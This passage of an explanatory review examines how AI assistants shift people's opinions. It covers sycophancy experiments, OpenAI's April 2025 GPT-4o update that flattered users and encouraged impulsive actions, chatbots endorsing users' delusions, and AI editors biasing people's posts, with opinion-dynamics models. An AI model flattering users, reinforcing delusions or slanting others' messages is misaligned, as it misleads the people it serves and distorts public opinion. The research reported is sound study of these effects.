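where J is the strength of conformity, d is the average number of contacts, and ω is the share of connections that lead to informed people. Contacts between ordinary users do not appear in the formula because those users drift together, as in the town whose residents bring each other to an extreme. With J = 0.1, six contacts each and a tenth of connections leading to informed people, the gain falls by only 0.06. But the informed people also pull others towards the truth as their own beliefs improve, so their total effect is larger than this reduction.

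### Do assistants move towards their users?

Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of ordinary conversations between 38 US students and a chatbot, averaging 90 queries per student. They then gave five language models ten descriptions of personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest this person had done anything wrong.

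Without any earlier conversation, between 30% and 73% of responses were sycophantic, depending on the model. Adding a short user profile extracted from the student's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Llama became more agreeable when given the full conversations, but GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, did not.

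Some of this increase had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated text of the same length raised the rate by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. In Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, MIT's account of the study, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

The models mirrored political views more selectively. The students rated how closely explanations of ten policy topics reflected their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Access to earlier conversations made no significant difference on average for either model tested, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini. But students rated explanations a quarter to half a point higher when a model had inferred their views very accurately than when it had inferred nothing. Assistants may therefore mirror the politics of users who reveal their views, and give more uniform explanations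 to everyone else.

The study shows that assistants can move towards their users' political views, but it cannot show whether they go beyond them. The highest rating means "very similar to my political views", so a response that went beyond those views would probably have received a lower rating, just like one that fell short.

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured both the person's and the model's side of a conversation. They assigned each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics and instructed GPT-4o to argue against that person's opinion. A control group read an opposing statement instead. Everyone spent at least ten minutes on the task.

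| | Average change in the person's opinion | Average change in the model's stance |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing statement only | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with personal information | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Changes are measured in points on a 5-point scale, regardless of direction. People who talked to the chatbot changed no more than the control group, after allowing for chance. Their opinions could still change, since reading a statement also produced a change of about three quarters of a point. The model changed more than the people. The average distance between a person and the standard chatbot fell from 3.5 points to 1.7, and the model typically moved towards neutral without crossing to the person's side.

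Jiang and colleagues conclude that personal information made the shifts larger, but a rough calculation from their averages suggests that the difference between the two chatbots could be due to chance. Participants also noticed much less convergence than the researchers measured, so a user whose assistant had backed down might think it had held a balanced view all along.

In this experiment the assistant moved toward its users' views without reaching them, which corresponds to k below 1. But the researchers had told it to oppose its users, so the result shows how far it gave way under those instructions rather than what it would do by default.

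There are hints of overshooting in other tasks. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, GPT models expressed their assigned beliefs more strongly than instructed, on both sides of neutral. Claude did so mainly on the negative side, and Llama shifted all the beliefs downwards. *Stance Drift* (2026) measured how models changed the stance of messages. GPT-5.4 made the stance stronger on the same side in about 33% of messages and milder in 0.2%, compared with 16% and 9% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Neither result gives a value of k for an assistant answering a user's question, and the differences between models suggest no single value would fit all of them.

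An assistant does more than reflect its user's latest message. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 29% of their messages, compared with 15% for the users.

The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each delusional message predicted later ones. Users' messages were strongly but briefly associated with the chatbot's replies. The association between the chatbot's messages and what users later wrote was weaker but lasted longer. The strongest association was between the chatbot's own earlier and later messages, as a chatbot that had adopted an idea from its user tended to keep expressing it.

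These 19 people had unusually severe experiences and chose to donate their conversations, mostly through a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them. The study was not an experiment, so something else could have influenced what both the users and the chatbots said. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with a model in which the assistant mirrors the user with the same effect in every exchange. The assistant may keep defending what a user said earlier even after the user begins to doubt it.

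### One update for every user

Most models of opinion change give each source of influence a fixed strength, but an assistant's influence can become stronger or weaker overnight for all its users.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of weekly users at the time at 500 million.

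The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made sycophancy worse.

Nobody measured what the update did to users' opinions, but the overshoot example shows why even a small change could matter. Suppose the update raised k from 1.1 to 1.3, with μ = 0.3, for users whose friends shrink their opinions by 5.7% after each exchange. Those opinions would go from fading by nearly 3% per exchange to growing by nearly 3%, so all of these users would cross the tipping point at once. With one exchange a day, an opinion of 0.2 would reach only about 0.22 after four days but 0.8 after 50, so how quickly a company notices a problem can matter as much as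 how large it is.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not reveal the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI has since started adding such tests to its release process.

Users' approval can also increase sycophancy directly. Ghosh and colleagues describe a model by Gallacher in which a chatbot becomes more or less sycophantic in response to its user's satisfaction. In the model, this feedback speeds up the slide into false beliefs. If a company trains on ratings from all its users, k depends partly on what those users reward. Someone who never rates an answer, or who would prefer criticism, still gets an assistant partly shaped by other people's ratings.

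## Experiments with people who consult an assistant

Whether a mirroring assistant makes its users more extreme depends on its amplification factor k, which cannot be derived from the models. Randomised experiments from 2025 and 2026 give a first indication of k. In most of them, people talked to a chatbot for three to ten minutes, and researchers compared their choices or opinions with those of people who had a different chat or none. Standard chatbots mostly left people about as far apart as before or brought them closer together. Chatbots instructed to agree sometimes made their users slightly more extreme.

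### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest experiment, recruiting 1,510 US adults in March 2026. Each participant made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. They decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between savings and an investment fund, and how strongly to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Other tasks had a correct answer, such as estimating a taxpayer's bill. The tasks came from an earlier study by other economists, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick ones that suited a particular result.

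Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, for instance towards sending the stranger a lot or towards sending little or nothing. The computer then chose one of three conditions at random:

- no chat
- a chat with a standard chatbot, whose instructions imitated the style of products such as ChatGPT
- a chat with a more sycophantic chatbot, which had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

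Each participant made some decisions under each condition. The chats lasted about three minutes, and the suggested opening message included which way the participant was leaning. Half the chats used GPT-5.2 and half used the older GPT-4o.

Polarisation here is the gap between the average final choices of people who first leaned opposite ways. Suppose that, without a chat, people who leaned towards generosity sent $2.00 on average and the others sent $0.80, a gap of $1.20. If the averages after a chat were $1.90 and $0.90, the gap would be $1.00, and the chatbot would have reduced polarisation. People often drift back from a first impression without any advice, but this cannot explain a difference between the conditions, because the participants who had no chat had also stated a leaning.

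The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments in an average chat were on the user's side. Yet the gap between users with opposite leanings narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, from about 1.03 without a chat. People who leaned towards higher choices came down by 0.11, and people who leaned towards lower ones went up by 0.10.

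The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although only 10 of these results were statistically significant even by a lenient standard. The gap showed signs of widening only in how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Moral and non-moral tasks gave similar results, as did tasks with and without a correct answer.

The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user, and on average 77% of its arguments were supportive. With this version, the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations narrower than without a chat, a difference that chance could easily explain. The extra flattery therefore cancelled most of the moderating effect but did not push people further apart than they would have been without advice.

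Only six of the 249 researchers who made forecasts predicted this combination, in which the chatbot would narrow the gap but sycophancy would reduce the narrowing. Most (82.3%) thought a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap, and about 10% thought more flattery would make people more moderate.

### Why biased advice can still moderate

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot made people's views more moderate because it gave them useful information. Someone who leans one way has probably thought of more reasons on that side, so even a biased list of arguments can give them more new reasons for the other side than for their own.

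For example, suppose a user has thought of four reasons for a choice and one against, so 80% of their reasons favor it. The chatbot adds three new reasons for the choice and two against. The user now has seven for and three against, so the share in favor falls to 70%, even though most of the chatbot's reasons also favored the choice.

In the experiment's averages, the narrowing shrank from 0.22 to 0.03 standard deviations as the chatbot's share of supporting arguments rose from 62% to 77%. If that trend continued in a straight line, the narrowing would disappear at about 80%. This estimate is rough, since sampling error in the 0.03 figure alone would allow anything from about 75% to about 91%, and the share at which the narrowing disappears could differ for other topics.

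Three other explanations fit the results less well. If flattery had put people off, more flattery would have narrowed the gap further. If the chats had merely given people more time to think, the effect should have been larger in tasks where people took longer, and it was not. If the chats had made people answer more carelessly, accuracy should have fallen, but errors in tasks with a correct answer shrank by 0.12 standard deviations.

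Conlon and Schwardmann also treat people's certainty as evidence that the chatbot informed them. After a standard chat, people were 0.14 standard deviations more certain that their choice was close to the best one in tasks with a correct answer, and 0.12 more certain in the others. This argument is weak because the more sycophantic chatbot increased certainty more than the standard one but reduced errors less, so certainty rose partly for reasons other than better information.

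The accuracy result supports the explanation for tasks with a correct answer. For matters of taste or values, nobody can say whether people chose better or merely more alike. An assistant that gives everybody the same few considerations could lead a generous person and a thrifty one to choose more similarly without improving either person's decision.

The rise in certainty matters because, in the relative agreement model, people who are more certain are harder to influence. A standard assistant might leave its users both more moderate and more certain, which in that model would make them harder for extremists to convert. But Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how sure they were of their own choice, not how willing they were to listen to someone else.

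### Chatbots that agree about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. The experiments concerned political attitudes, such as views on abortion or gun control, rather than decisions about how much to invest.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short chat with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the model in its standard form, some with a version instructed to validate their views, and some with a version instructed to question them. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the chat.

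In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) reports that people who talked to the validating chatbot became 2.68 percentage points more extreme than the control group. Their certainty rose by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points. Standard GPT-4o did not make people significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

The second experiment used GPT-5 and switched the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. To separate two parts of sycophancy, the researchers let some chatbots present facts and limited others to agreeing or disagreeing. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to an agreeing one ended up more extreme than people who talked to a disagreeing one. The researchers found no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts.

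That result bears on the partisan confidence model, in which agreement alone makes people more extreme. In a short chat with a machine, agreement seems to have this effect only when it comes with new material. Failing to find a difference does not rule out a small effect, and agreement from a friend may influence people more than agreement from a chatbot. But the result fits the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which a chatbot misled its users by choosing which true facts to tell them.

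The simulated users in that model were safer when they suspected flattery, but real people may not suspect it. Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased.

### A wider spread of opinions after ten minutes

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested standard models on a much wider range of political questions. 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals on one of 12 topics, such as voting rules, taxes, climate policy and the regulation of chatbots. The topics covered 65 proposals in all, and the policy chats lasted ten minutes on average. The other participants talked about travel.

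The researchers chose these proposals because earlier deliberative polls had covered them. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens, has them read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree, and then repeats the survey. The chatbots shifted average opinion on the proposals in broadly the same directions as the polls had.

But unlike the polls, the chatbots did not bring people closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions had fallen by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the policy chats. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly after the chats.

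Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain this contrast, but they did not test this. It is also uncertain whether chatbots increased the spread at all. The rise from before to after was statistically significant, but the difference from the people who talked about travel was not (p = 0.07).

Random movement can also widen the spread of opinions, even if people don't tend to move in the direction they already leaned. If opinions had a standard deviation of 3 points at the start, changes unrelated to those opinions and averaging two thirds of a point in size would raise the standard deviation by 0.11. Individual answers in the study changed by about one point on average. Comparing people who started on opposite sides of each proposal, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, would help to separate random movement from polarisation.

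### People prefer agreement but move more when challenged

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,000 participants in the UK chatted with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers instructed GPT-5 to argue for or against a position, such as higher taxes on the rich or spending on space exploration. They chose the side at random rather than basing it on the user's opinion, so about half of the participants with a view got an assistant that shared it.

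People rated an assistant that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, but their opinions changed more when the assistant disagreed with them. A user's impression of who has influenced them is therefore a poor measure of influence.

Plain averaging predicts this pattern, since people have further to move toward an opposing opinion. Takács and colleagues found the same pattern when people saw another participant's opinion. A very narrow confidence bound would predict the opposite. But participants had to stay in the conversation for at least three minutes, so the experiment cannot show how many would have left an assistant that disagreed with them.

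The comparison also lacked a control group, since every participant had a political chat. People whose first answers happen to be unusually favourable tend to give less favourable ones the next time, whatever they hear in between. Such a drop would look like persuasion by an opposing assistant and resistance to an agreeing one. But it cannot explain the whole result, because participants moved on average about 0.2 points on a five-point scale towards whichever side the assistant argued.

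Other experiments also suggest that people's views shift when chatbots oppose them. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had chatbots argue against the most polarised political views of 1,035 participants, and those views became less polarised. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports larger shifts with an opposing chatbot than with either of the two alternatives tested. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an election study in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

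These chatbots were fixed voices, and the results support the assumption that people can listen to an assistant whose position is far from their own, but they do not show how long the influence lasts. The side a chatbot appears to speak for may also matter. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested conversations in which a chatbot on the user's own side disagreed with them, or one on the opposing side agreed. These conversations reduced polarisation, which in this study includes how partisans feel about each other.

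### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. In the gun-control experiment, the validating chatbot made people 2.68 points more extreme than a chat about pets did. The difference between the validating and questioning chatbots was nearly 5 points, because the questioning chatbot had made its users more moderate. Without a neutral control group, researchers could attribute that whole difference to flattery, when part of it came from people being challenged.

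One of the best-known findings on sycophancy has the same problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation about a personal conflict, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends than people who talked to a chatbot designed not to flatter. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, this comparison cannot show whether people would have done better without any chatbot.

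Topics matter because people have more left to learn about some than others. Many Americans have heard the main arguments about guns, but few have thought about the best way to divide a budget between two unfamiliar goods. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the gap narrowed by 0.36 standard deviations where participants had made a mistake on the comprehension questions, and by 0.19 where they had not. The difference was in the direction their explanation predicts but was not statistically significant.

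A chatbot can also have little useful information to offer. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people try to discover a hidden rule, and more examples that fit their first guess do little to show whether it is wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a finding by Batista and Griffiths that AI may strengthen confirmation bias in this task.

An assistant may also affect choices and attitudes differently. Many of the 30 decisions affected how much money participants received, which gave them a reason to use good advice. Giving a stronger answer to a question about abortion costs no money and can express loyalty to a side. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters tied to people's identity.

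Finally, some researchers tested standard models, while others instructed a model to agree. A result from an instructed model shows what a company could build or a user could request, not what most people get from an ordinary assistant.

### What the results imply for the amplification factor

None of these studies measured k directly, because they recorded how far users moved but not how far the assistant's position was from neutral. The averaging rule connects the two. If an assistant voices kx to someone at x, one conversation multiplies the gap between two opposing groups by 1 + μ(k − 1). Any lean the assistant has towards one side shifts both groups equally, so it doesn't change the gap.

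In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the standard chatbot multiplied the gap by about 0.79. This implies that k was about 0.58 if users moved halfway to the position they heard (μ = 0.5), or about 0.3 if they moved 30% of the way (μ = 0.3). Under averaging, users cannot move past the position they heard, so k was at most about 0.79. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.97 of its size without a chat, which implies a k of about 0.94 if μ = 0.5.

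| Chatbot | Compared with | Result | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann, standard | No chat | Gap between leanings narrowed by a fifth | Below 1 |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, more sycophantic | No chat | No significant change in the gap | Close to 1 |
| Rathje and colleagues, standard GPT-4o | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity | Not clearly above 1 |
| Rathje and colleagues, validating | Chat about pets | Extremity rose by 2.68 points | Above 1 |
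| Hewitt and colleagues, six standard models | Chat about travel | No significant difference in spread | Not clearly different from 1 |

The experiment by Eder and colleagues has no place in the table because the assistant's position did not depend on the user's.

Inferring a k above 1 for the validating chatbot assumes that people average their opinion with the chatbot's. Under directional updating, arguments no stronger than a person's own opinion could also make that opinion more extreme. Either way, the effect of one chat was small. If extremity runs from 0 at neutral to 100 at the end of the scale, and a typical participant started at 50, an increase of 2.68 points is about 5%. With μ = 0.3, this gives a k of about 1.18.

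That is close to the value of 1.2 in the earlier example, where a user went from mild support to near the end of the scale in 28 exchanges. But the example assumed that every exchange had the same effect as the first. If one-sided facts are responsible, the tenth chat about gun control should have less effect than the first, because the assistant will have run out of strong facts that the user has not heard. The same reasoning applies to moderation, so a standard assistant that narrows a gap by a fifth in one conversation will not necessarily narrow it by another fifth in the next.

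### Do people want a more flattering assistant?

A company could raise k if its users rewarded flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people wanted more flattery than they already got. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, seem to have found the opposite. They had 500 people each briefly discuss a personal problem with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, without telling them which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Their reasons were mostly that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, not that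 its advice was more useful.

The two results are compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues used a second pass of the model to remove affirming language from the neutral chatbot's answers, so it was less agreeable than a normal assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a normal amount of agreement with an unusually large amount. People may like some agreement and lose interest when there is too much. They may also want more comfort about a personal problem than about an investment.

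Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about 65% were less one-sided than the experiment's standard chatbot. Models released since 2024 showed no significant trend towards more sycophancy.

Frequent users were not more vulnerable either. The chats narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. Participants also did not prefer to have AI advice on the decisions where it polarised them most. These comparisons are reassuring, although frequent users may differ from others in ways unrelated to their experience of AI.

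### Weeks of use instead of minutes

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the few long trials of sycophancy. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, mostly situations where they might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

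Among people with the sycophantic chatbot, certainty after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, though it should have risen steadily if flattery built up certainty. Their certainty was higher than that of people with the challenging chatbot but no different from that of people with the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot also had no significant effect on intellectual humility, meaning people's readiness to accept that they might be wrong.

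This result is evidence against the idea that flattery makes people surer of everything. It is weaker evidence on whether people's views harden on one issue when they keep returning to it. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, and participants chose from 16 topics, so a view from the first week had little chance to build up. In the models, users become extreme because they start each exchange with the opinion they held at the end of the last one.

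*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did include memory. In it, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional subjects or UK policy, and to use a model that either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations. People clearly noticed the memory, but it had little effect on how engaging they found the chatbot or on their wellbeing.

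The trial was about attachment and wellbeing, so it does not answer the question for political opinions. A similar trial could answer it if researchers also measured participants' opinions at the beginning and end. Such a trial would be worth running because Jain and colleagues found that information from earlier conversations can make some assistants more agreeable, and most of the opinion experiments used chatbots that had no prior information about their users.

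Kirk and colleagues also found that early reactions to a chatbot can differ from later ones. They varied how strongly the chatbot behaved like a friend. In the first session, the friendly versions scored 11 points higher for engagement than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. People might tire of flattery in a similar way, though friendliness is not the same as agreement.

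### What people choose to discuss, and with whom

Most of these experiments gave people a subject to talk about, but politics seldom comes up outside the laboratory. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, examined 4.3 million real conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. Users mostly wanted information or help with a text or document, and only a small minority stated an opinion.

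At that rate, someone who had one conversation a day would have about 14 political ones a year, rarely about the same issue. In most of them the user would state no opinion for the assistant to mirror. The conversations studied come from users who agreed to share them or made them public, so they may not be typical. But they suggest that mirroring would change most people's politics much more slowly than the examples with daily exchanges imply.

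Political talk also comes in bursts that the average doesn't show. Zu compared conversations just before and just after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 US election. Political conversations in the United States became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, while those elsewhere did not. An assistant that mirrors its users would have stronger opinions and emotions to reflect at such moments, and an experiment in a quiet month could miss this.

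*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month field experiment to test whether assistants moderate or mirror their users' politics. Some participants would use an assistant as they liked, and others would use one instructed to give balanced perspectives. Participants would choose their own topics, and the experiment would cover far more of their ordinary use.

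Even that design would compare individuals, while the models describe populations. A participant who hears five good arguments for nuclear power may repeat them to a neighbour who has never used the assistant, or drop them when a friend objects. If the neighbour belongs to the control group, the experiment will underestimate the assistant's influence.

Assistants might also replace some of these conversations. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had just discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly than users of a neutral one that they had talked it through enough. Over the three-week trial, however, the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but found it slightly less satisfying. In the partisan confidence model, an assistant does the most harm when it replaces contact with people outside the user's group.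 To test for this, researchers would have to record whom users talk to about an issue and what those people think, as well as how much time users spend with others.

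## AI that edits or suggests messages between people

An AI assistant can influence people who never consult it by changing the messages they receive from others. A resident who mildly supports the power station might ask an assistant to polish a post, and all the resident's neighbours would then read the polished version.

### What happens to a post when AI improves it

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured how such edits change the opinion a post expresses. They gave nine language models from five families human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including nuclear energy. They asked the models to improve an existing post or turn an argument into a post, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. They scored each text before and after from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using a set of classifiers that identified the correct side for 87% to 90% of the human-written texts.

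The edits shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics, and the direction tended to be the same for models from different companies. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the study, *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, the edits favoured gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and went against atheism and the death penalty.

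The main analysis left out edits that reversed a post's position, because few users would publish them. But reversals were common and mostly matched the model's bias. On nuclear energy, Gemma 3 12B turned 27% of the arguments against it into posts in favour and only 0.5% of the arguments in favour into posts against. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 11% and 2%.

The researchers also asked each model to write a statement about each topic. The correlation between these stated opinions and the bias in the edits was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in bias. The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism, for example, but their edits tended to shift posts against it. A model's stated opinion is therefore a poor predictor of how it will edit other people's posts.

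The audit compares the same text before and after editing, so the edits almost certainly caused the change in score. But the classifiers may partly be measuring upbeat tone rather than support. When the researchers told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, the scores moved as expected, so the scores do track opinion to some extent.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which involved AI, and thought the writers seemed more opinionated when they had used it. Writers objected to many of the distortions in how they came across but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even after learning about them, so letting users approve each edit is a weak safeguard.

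AI can also add context to a message when someone reads it. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the "Explain this post" feature on X, which uses the model Grok to do this, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most claims supported it and 4% opposed it. They removed the feature's four guidelines one at a time and traced the imbalance to one that encouraged Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, neither the extra support for pro-life posts nor the extra opposition to pro-choice posts was statistically significant. A platform can therefore change the direction of an AI's bias with a single sentence of instructions, though they did not measure whether the explanations changed readers' minds.

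### An unseen neighbour

To work out what biased edits could do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues added them to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. This works like DeGroot averaging, except that people always keep some weight on the opinion they started with:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij x_j(t)

Here λ_i is person i's stubbornness, between 0 and 1, and W_ij is the share of i's remaining attention that goes to j. People who listen to each other move closer together but rarely agree completely, as *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations* (2023) points out. The model can therefore explain lasting disagreement without a confidence bound.

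With an AI editor, people respond to f(x_j), the opinion in j's edited message, instead of j's real opinion x_j. In the simplest version, the editor moves every message part of the way towards a fixed point ν:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The closer m is to 1, the lighter the edit. Putting this into the update rule gives

x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i)m Σ_j W_ij x_j(t) + (1 − λ_i)(1 − m)ν

The three weights add up to 1. The last one applies to the unseen neighbour, who always holds opinion ν and whom nobody can ignore.

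Suppose Anna starts with an opinion of 0.3 and Ben with 0.5, and they listen only to each other. The AI editor moves each message a tenth of the way to 0.8, so Anna's first message arrives as 0.35 and Ben's as 0.53. If both have a stubbornness of 0.3, each gives 30% of their weight to their own first opinion, 63% to the other's real opinion and 7% to the editor's target of 0.8, which acts like an unseen neighbour.

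| | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting opinions | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Final opinions without an editor, stubbornness 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Final opinions with the editor, stubbornness 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Final opinions with the editor, stubbornness 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

### How small edits add up

The editor raises Anna's and Ben's first messages by only 0.04 on average, but with a stubbornness of 0.3, their average opinion rises by nearly 0.08. When an edited message raises Ben's opinion, his next message starts from that higher opinion, and the editor raises that message too.

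Tsirtsis and colleagues proved that the final shift in the average opinion equals the average change the editor would make to people's starting opinions, multiplied by

(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

The multiplier in the example is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, and it rises to 4.7 when stubbornness is 0.1. It is above 1 whenever m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. The proof assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and that each person has as much influence on others as others have on them, as in a network of friends who influence each other equally.

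Opinions can stay moderate even when the multiplier is large, because the multiplier is largest for light edits, which have little bias to multiply, and the average can never move past ν. With a stubbornness of 0.3, Anna and Ben's average moves only 19% of the way to 0.8. It would reach 0.8 only if they had no attachment to their first opinions, as in DeGroot averaging with a fixed voice. This kind of editor can therefore produce an extreme consensus only if ν is extreme and people are hardly stubborn.

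The researchers then simulated real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus, using the edits they had measured for Gemma 3 12B instead of a straight-line formula. The Twitter network had about 81,000 users. The average opinion on abortion was initially against and became more favourable as more people used the editor. When 60% of people used it, the average shifted by up to 8.9 times the editor's initial bias. The shift was largest when opinions were almost balanced, the editor favoured the smaller side and people were not very stubborn.

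The simulation used real networks but placed supporters and opponents in them at random, whereas real users tend to follow people who agree with them. An opponent surrounded by other opponents would receive fewer favourable messages for the editor to strengthen.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also let influence change during the simulation. The average opinion moved further in the direction of the editor's bias when people with strong opinions used the editor less. It moved less far when people became less stubborn as others disagreed with them more. The second result is surprising because less stubborn people were easier to shift when stubbornness was fixed. Results about fixed influence may therefore not hold once influence can change.

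### Editors that exaggerate

The theorem covers only editors that bring opinions closer together, because it requires m to be below 1. But in the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI made writers seem more opinionated, which suggests that some editors push opinions away from neutral. Readers might also have been responding to a more confident tone, which would matter in the relative agreement model, where more certain speakers have more influence.

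The Friedkin–Johnsen rule can include an editor that exaggerates messages. Suppose the editor turns an opinion x into kx, capped at the ends of a scale from −1 to 1, just as an overshooting assistant does. If everyone in a group starts at 0.2 with a stubbornness of 0.3, and k is 1.2, the group settles at 0.375. Even if the editor turned every message into 1, the group would settle at 0.76, because each person still gives 30% of the weight to their starting opinion of 0.2.

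A group that starts at neutral has a tipping point at k = 1/(1 − λ), or about 1.43 for the same stubbornness. When k is below this value, opinions return to neutral after a small disturbance, but when k is above it, a slight push to either side moves the whole group to 0.7 on that side.

The effect of an AI editor that exaggerates people's messages depends on how far those people have already sorted themselves into like-minded groups. Exaggeration does less harm when people hear both sides equally, because the exaggerated messages cancel out, but it drives supporters and opponents apart if they hear only their own side.

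Röttger and colleagues also tested persuasion with another 8,798 readers. AI writing persuaded them more when the AI had distorted the message more, which supports the assumption that distorted messages influence the people who read them. But the experiment did not follow messages through a network, so the multiplier remains a prediction.

### Smooth shifts or thresholds?

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model with an editor that pulls opinions towards ν, there is always a single final outcome, which changes only slightly if the editor is made slightly stronger. In a bounded-confidence model, the same small change can determine whether people end up agreeing.

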